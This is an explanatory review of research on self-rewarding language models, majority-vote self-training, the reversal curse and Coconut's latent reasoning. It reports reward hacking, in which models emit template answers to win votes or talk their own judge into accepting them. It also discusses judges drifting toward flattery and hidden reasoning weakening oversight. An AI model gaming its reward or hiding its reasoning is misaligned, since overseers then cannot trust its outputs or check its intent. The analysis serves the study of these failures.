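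Meta-Rewarding trains the actor and the judge but not the meta-judge, whose behaviour changed because all three roles share the same weights. The method therefore moved the untrained role that worried the researchers from the judge to the meta-judge. Adding a meta-meta-judge would presumably leave that new role untrained.

A fixed reward model isn't necessarily better, though. Training with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model about four times the size of the Llama model, gave a win rate of 24.6% after one round, against 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

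### When the best and worst answers converge

Judging would get harder each round even if the judge stayed the same, because the responses being compared get closer in quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The gap in score between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. The same model writes both, so the rejected responses also get better as the model improves.

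This matters because each DPO update follows the difference

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which to change the weights to make a response likelier. If the two responses are nearly the same, the two terms nearly cancel and the model has little to learn. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on this difference that shrinks as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge, and they conclude that training collapses. Their own results look milder than that. The length-controlled win rate of ordinary self-rewarding went from 13.3% after the first round to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%, so the learning signal had weakened but the model was still improving.

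Their fix is to take the two responses from versions of the model at different stages of training. The rejected response usually comes from the original model. For the chosen one, they train a temporary "future" model and use its best response if that scores higher than the current model's. Two rounds of this took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and reached 27.9%. Using old rejected responses alone, the simpler half of the method, reached 25.7% and so accounted for most of the benefit. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage was smaller (38.7% against 35.6%).

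In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tested self-judging directly by replacing the 8-billion-parameter model's own scores with those of AutoJ, a separate judge. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as the model's own judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did better. Self-judging removed the need for a separate judge but had no evident advantage in quality.

### Voting instead of judging

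For reasoning problems, Sukhbaatar and his colleagues soon replaced the judge with a vote. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), on which Sukhbaatar was seventh of nine authors, the model solves each problem eight times. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. The idea is that wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. Pairs with a wider vote margin count for more, so a six-to-one vote gets a weight of $(6-1)/8 = 0.625$.

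Two rounds of training raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 41.2% to 63.9%. Training with the correct answers gave 64.3%, and training with an outside reward model gave only 50.1%. The 63.9% is a strong result for a method that doesn't use the correct answers, but a third round added little. Voting also requires a model that is already right fairly often. On the harder MATH problems, only about a quarter of the training questions produced a clear majority, and accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%.

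In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer training on majority votes. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses reinforcement learning instead of a few rounds of DPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each solution that matched the current majority answer.

At first, accuracy on unseen competition problems rose about as fast as it did when training with true answers. On the largest and hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same template answer, whatever the question. This earned the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always win the vote.

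Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the damage by stopping early, which requires a small set of problems with known answers, or delay it by training on the easiest third of the problems. When they took all the votes from the original model and never updated them, training became stable and accuracy was about the same. This weakens the case for improving a judge along with the actor, since here updating the source of rewards made training unstable and had no clear benefit.

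A theoretical result from 2026 points the same way, despite its title. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model whose reward for a response is the log-probability it already gives that response, $r_t(y|x) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$. There is no written judgement and no score out of five. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that after $T$ rounds

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

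Here $y_T^*$ is the response with the highest probability under the final model, $n$ is the number of examples per round and $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. The constant $c$ is the model's lowest confidence in its top response during training, and $\gamma$ is that response's smallest lead over the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ measures the model's initial uncertainty. It would be 100 if the initial model's top response had a probability of 1% on every prompt.

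Only $v_T$ depends on how unsure the model was at the start, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an unsure model can become a confident one. But the left-hand side is the probability that the model lacks confidence in its own favourite response, and the formula doesn't include correctness. A model that gave the same template answer to every question with near certainty would satisfy the guarantee. Fu and colleagues explain how self-training makes a model consistent, but consistency helps only if the model's favourite answers were mostly right to begin with.

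### How much outside truth does a model need?

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far a model can improve without access to correct answers. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Puzzles with more people are harder. The model checked each of its solutions several times, and the researchers built preference pairs from the verdicts that were consistent enough.

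Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters started at 31.0% accuracy. Self-training raised this to 40.7% after one round, 44.1% after three rounds, and 44.8% with a curriculum that moved from easy to harder puzzles. The same curriculum with true answers reached 53.3%. On puzzles with six to eight people, more than in the training puzzles, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 20.6% with the self-trained curriculum and to 28.2% with true answers.

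Size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved at best, while the 12-billion model went from 47.5% to 52.8% when it could revise its solutions after its own feedback. With true answers, it reached 53.6%. Qi and colleagues also found that the model became better at checking solutions after a round of training, which gives some support to the idea that actor and judge improve together. However, the chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts hardly changed, so self-training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Stronger models may improve more, but this study doesn't test any near the current frontier.

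Sukhbaatar's later papers look for the missing information outside the model. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, with Sukhbaatar as eighth of ten authors, return to the scheme of Alice and Bob, in which one controller sets tasks for another. A model in the role of Challenger reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The same model, as Reasoner, then has to answer without seeing the document. The Challenger's reward for a valid question is

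$$r_C = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mathrm{Var}-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the Reasoner's results, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Four correct answers out of eight give a variance of 0.25 and the full reward of 1. One correct answer out of eight gives about 0.37, and none or all eight about 0.04. The Challenger therefore does best with questions that the Reasoner gets right half the time.

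Training with 20,000 documents raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. In a separate comparison, the model scored 43.9% when trained with documents and 40.7% when trained without them. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material will plateau or collapse, because a model's errors compound and its existing knowledge gives it nothing new to learn from. The 3.2-point difference supports using documents, but the version trained without them also improved and did not collapse in that run. Documents also don't guarantee a correct answer key, because the model that extracts the answers can misread the text.

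*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), with Sukhbaatar as last author, has a model invent tasks that involve software tools and write code to test the solutions. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (January 2026), which he also co-wrote, uses the judge earlier in training. An already trained model scores possible continuations of a text while a new model is still learning from documents.

A model that judges itself may need very little ground truth to keep improving, at least in arithmetic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K by asking the model "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with true answers. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, because Liu and colleagues measured 72.6%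 for the same model before this training, using a different prompt.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and when acting as judge it accepted that claim. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not help, because the actor found phrases that worked on most of them. Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and with just 1% accuracy fell only slightly.

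### Who decides what counts as better?

For arithmetic, someone can supply that 1%. Nobody has an answer key for whether a reply is honest or advice is wise, and a self-judging model seems most useful for these tasks. This is the core of the safety objection to self-rewarding. In RLHF, people at least make the comparisons that define a better response, whereas in a self-rewarding loop that definition is part of the model and can change whenever the model trains. If the judge came to prefer flattery, the actor would learn to flatter, and the rising scores would look like improvement.

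Wu and colleagues noticed their meta-judge's bias because they looked for it, and they could compare the judge with human rankings and GPT-4. Those checks become weaker as model outputs become too difficult for people to assess, which is the situation self-rewarding is meant for. Wu and colleagues nonetheless present their results as evidence that improvement without human feedback is a promising route to aligning superhuman systems.

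Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster took a different view in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025). They call self-improvement dangerous and argue that developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which AI systems get better at doing research with people, and people's own understanding grows too. They expect this to be faster as well as safer. Weston co-wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and many other papers with Sukhbaatar, but Sukhbaatar did not co-write this one, so it is not evidence of his views.

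Co-improvement would keep people involved in deciding what counts as better, but they would still have to evaluate work they find hard to follow, which is the difficulty that motivated self-rewarding. The proposal depends on AI systems making that work easier to understand, and on people being able to tell when an explanation is merely persuasive.

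## Reverse Training and Coconut: changing how a model reads and reasons

Self-rewarding changes where a model's scores come from. Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, Sukhbaatar also co-wrote papers on changing the order in which a model reads its training text and the form its reasoning takes before it answers. The last of these papers describes a method called Coconut, which replaces written reasoning with vectors that people can't read, and this raises a question about oversight.

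### The reversal curse

A language model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "A" when asked who or what B is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. In a test on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it identified the child only 33% of the time.

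Outsiders don't know exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training and the model was then given the description, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Models had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they learn facts in training, not in a failure to understand the logic.

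One simple explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. The sentence "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise is the son of", but not to predict "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of". As *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) puts it, training raises $p(b|a)$ but guarantees nothing about $p(a|b)$. Common facts appear online in both orders, which hides the problem, but a rare fact may appear in only one.

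### Training in both directions

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, with Sukhbaatar as last of four authors, proposed a direct remedy. They make a reversed copy of each training text and train on both versions. The model still predicts from left to right, so the reversed text is in effect a second language. They tried four ways of reversing:

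| Variant | "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes |
|---|---|
| Token | eiffer Pf Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Entity-preserving | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise |
| Random-segment | of Mary Lee Pfeiffer / the son / Tom Cruise is |

The token example assumes that the model splits "Pfeiffer" into two tokens. The entity-preserving variant uses a separate program to find names and keeps the words in each name in order. The random-segment variant cuts the text into chunks of up to $k$ tokens and reverses the order of the chunks. The slashes stand for a special marker between chunks.

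A small artificial task showed why reversal should keep names intact. The model learned pairs of made-up names, half of them in both directions and the rest in one, and then had to reverse the one-direction pairs. Standard training scored zero. Word reversal scored 95.8% with two-word names but 2.0% with five-word names, while entity-preserving reversal scored 100% with both. Reversing random segments also scored 100%, provided $k$ was at least the length of the name.

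In a second test, the model had to name a person from an invented biography. It gave the full name 99.0% of the time with entity-preserving reversal, but never did so with word reversal. Word reversal reached 99.3% when the question asked only for the last name, which comes first in reversed text. No variant could identify a person from a birth date alone.

In the most realistic experiment, Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The Reverse Training model processed one trillion tokens of text in both directions, or two trillion in total. They compared it with two standard models. One had the same text (equal data), and the other processed two trillion tokens (equal compute), so it read twice as much distinct text. The celebrity columns show how often at least one of ten attempts was right.

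| Pretraining | Different text (trillion tokens) | Total processed (trillion tokens) | Celebrity to parent (%) | Parent to celebrity (%) | Average of nine standard benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal data | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Standard, equal compute | 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Reverse, token | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 48.1 |
| Reverse, word and entity | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
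| Reverse, random segments | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

Because finding names is slow, only 5% of the reversed text for the "word and entity" model used entity-preserving reversal. The rest used word reversal.

With equal data, every reversed model did at least slightly better on the standard benchmarks, but it also used twice the compute. With equal compute, the word-and-entity model was much better at the reverse questions and 1.8 points worse on the benchmarks. Reverse Training therefore looks most useful when a developer is short of text. The comparison lacks a standard model that reads the same trillion tokens twice, so it is hard to tell how much of the equal-data gain came from reversing the text and how much from extra training. Even the best model failed on nearly 90% of the reverse questions.

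Fine-tuning on invented facts produced much larger gains. With random segment reversal, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming a person from a description rose from 0% to 99.0%. Descriptions are longer and harder to reproduce than names, and accuracy at giving a description from a name rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. Entity-preserving reversal reached only 6.0% on this second task, since it keeps names whole but still reverses the word order within descriptions.

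### Has the curse gone away?

Later work suggests that training on both orders fixes the facts it covers without teaching a model to reverse facts in general. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied related methods that hide part of a sentence and train the model to fill it in. These methods worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the first-named entity. Otherwise, accuracy on reversals fell to zero. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, which suggests that the models stored them separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the problem to word order and reports that training on both orders largely removed it.

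Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether the benefit carries over to new facts. They added reversed and other derived facts to the training data for one set of invented knowledge, then tested the model on a second set without such additions. On the second set, it did no better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason before answering helped more. When asked to name a person from a description, the model listed names, recalled the description of each and stopped when one matched. This turns a reverse question into a series of forward ones, and so exploits a generation-verification gap. The method was still unreliable, because the model had to produce the right name first and often made mistakes when checking.

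In ordinary use, the reversal curse is now milder. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones without reasoning first, counting only facts it had demonstrably stored. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model that sees the candidate answers can check each one in the forward direction, as Gemini did in its written reasoning, even if it hasn't stored the reverse.

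The reversal curse may be avoidable even with left-to-right training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also proved that their method can work in a transformer with only one layer.

### Training written thoughts

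In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a model rewrite a prompt to remove irrelevant or opinionated text, then answer the rewritten version. On factual questions that included a user's opinion about the answer, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored when the opinion was left out.

System 2 Attention prescribes what the extra step should do. Thought Preference Optimization, which Sukhbaatar and his co-authors introduced in *Thinking LLMs* (2024), lets the model learn for itself which thoughts are useful:

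1. The model writes out its thoughts and then a response, eight times for each prompt.
2. A separate judge scores the responses without seeing the thoughts.
3. The outputs with the best and worst responses become a preference pair, with their thoughts included.
4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the process repeats.

If a plan leads to a better poem, the model becomes more likely to write similar plans, even though nobody scored the plan itself. The researchers chose this design partly because they had no judge that could evaluate thoughts and no good collection of human thoughts to train one on.

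Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct for thoughts initially lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to 17.3%. After three rounds of preference training, the win rate reached 52.5%. Most of that gain came from the training itself, because a model trained the same way without thoughts reached 48.4%. The advantage from thinking shrank from 4.1 points to 2.4 in the fourth round. This advantage extended to subjects such as marketing and health, where written reasoning had seemed to offer little.

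On the math benchmark GSM8K, the original model scored 69.7% when told to give only the answer. Training without thoughts lowered the score to 51.3%, and training with thoughts lowered it even more. Only 2.2% of the training prompts were mathematical, which probably explains much of the drop.

The judge never sees the thoughts, so the model has no direct incentive to make them look good and no incentive to make them accurate. *Thinking LLMs* notes that thoughts need not be in natural language. The researchers kept them in words because models learn from so much human writing and because people can inspect them. Two months later, Coconut gave up both advantages by moving reasoning out of words.

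### How Coconut reasons without words

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, called an embedding, and processes it through many layers. The vector that comes out of the last layer is the last hidden state. Normally the model uses it to choose one token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skip the token and feed the hidden state straight back in. Sukhbaatar was the second of seven authors. If $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$ and $z_{t+1}$ is the next input, then

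$$\text{written reasoning: } z_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}), \quad x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t); \qquad \text{Coconut: } z_{t+1} = h_t.$$

Here $W$ converts the hidden state into a score for every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Coconut keeps everything in $h_t$, most of which is lost when a model chooses a token. Hao and colleagues call each hidden state used this way a continuous thought. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, the model switches back to words and gives its answer. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate computation never becomes text.

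Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts to imitate, so the researchers start with written solutions and remove them in stages. For a problem with three steps, with ● for a continuous thought:

| Stage | Training sequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | question, ●, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | question, ● ●, step 3, answer |
| 3 | question, ● ● ●, answer |

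The loss covers only the text after the thoughts. A thought therefore only has to help the model predict what comes next, and doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. But training is slow, because the model must compute each thought before starting the next.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model even then, on GSM8K and on two logic tests that use made-up words, ProntoQA and ProsQA. They built ProsQA to include many dead ends. A miniature ProsQA question might be: "Sam is a blim. Every blim is a torp. Every blim is a quen. Every torp is a zade. Is Sam a zade or a merl?" The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens, including continuous thoughts, in brackets.

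| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

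Coconut scored 8.8 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, although it used a third of the tokens and about a third of the time. It scored 19.5 points higher on ProsQA, but two control models that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts did nearly as well. One control dropped the written steps, and the other replaced them with pause tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but carry nothing forward from one step to the next. On the logic tasks, then, the staged training produced almost all of the improvement. Continuous thoughts made a clear difference only in arithmetic, where they added at least 10 points over either control.

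The gains were also smaller in larger models. With Llama 3-8B, Coconut scored 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 42.2% when the model answered directly. Hao and colleagues suggest that more training on language may make it harder for a model to switch to latent reasoning.

### Can one vector hold several paths?

The paper's boldest claim is that a continuous thought can represent several lines of reasoning at once. In the miniature puzzle, a model reasoning in words has to go from "blim" to either "torp" or "quen", and may pick the dead end. A vector could represent both, for example as $\tfrac12 u_{\text{torp}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{quen}}$, where each $u$ is the vector for one word. Researchers call this superposition. The model could then explore all the options one level at a time, as in a breadth-first search.

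To look for this, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each possible next word. After one thought, the probability was spread over several options. In one example, the most likely option had a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, a word on a different branch had 0.87, so the model had not simply followed its first choice.

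Two 2025 papers co-written by three of Coconut's authors support the idea. *Reasoning by Superposition* used inner products to measure how closely each thought matched the vector for each word. The best matches were words at the edge of the search, as expected in a breadth-first search. *Emergence of Superposition* explains how training could produce this in a simplified transformer. The quantity that controls how strongly the model favours one local option stays bounded, so the model gives several plausible options similar weight.

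Independent tests in 2026 were much less favourable to Coconut as Hao and colleagues had trained it. When Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from a fine-tuned GPT-2, its accuracy on ProsQA stayed at 99.0%. In three other models, accuracy fell by at most one point. The model already ranked its final answer highest before the first thought, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut. The thoughts mattered more in small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and its vectors showed signs of superposition. This fits the theoretical work, which also concerns small models, but it doesn't support the claim about pretrained ones.

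In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same search-like pattern in a model with pause tokens, which doesn't feed vectors back, so the pattern can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search. Removing Coconut's thoughts barely changed its accuracy on ProsQA (98.0% to 97.8%) but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%.

Part of that last drop could come from giving the model an unfamiliar format. But when the researchers gave the model a different question and restored only the original thoughts, its output moved substantially back towards the original answer in arithmetic, and not at all on ProsQA. So the thoughts help determine the answer in arithmetic, where the researchers found little sign of superposition, but have almost no effect on ProsQA, the task Hao and colleagues had used to argue for superposition.

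*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments Coconut gained nothing from training on more than one valid solution to each problem. A model might learn more from the additional solutions if one vector could hold several lines of reasoning.

### What happens to oversight?

A written chain of thought lets people, or another model, look for mistakes and signs of bad intent before acting on an answer. Latent reasoning removes that text. This could be a serious problem for self-rewarding models, because the judge's written reasons are among the few parts of the loop that a person can check directly. None of the self-rewarding papers used latent reasoning, but nothing obvious prevents combining the two.

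One reply is that written reasoning was never a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer. Hao and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model can write one line of reasoning and use another. Models can also solve many problems without writing out their reasoning. After the staged training, GPT-2 solved 95.5% of the ProsQA problems with neither written steps nor continuous thoughts. Aswal and colleagues accept that written reasoning may be unfaithful but still regard it as a signal that people can monitor for harmful behaviour.

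Another reply is that researchers can probe the vectors. When Hao and colleagues converted the first thought on an arithmetic problem into tokens, the tokens often matched an intermediate result. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple linear method to recover representations of the written steps from the vectors, and describes the vectors as faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

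"Faithful" is too strong a word, because a vector can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues' controls show that a readable pattern can easily mislead. A better test is to change an intermediate value in the question and see whether the decoded reasoning and the answer change together. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) applied this test to a new type of model with a built-in decoder that turns its latent reasoning into text. The answers followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in earlier latent models, so developers can make latent reasoning easier to read if they design for it. But the decoded text contained all the expected intermediate results, in the right order, for only about half of the questions.
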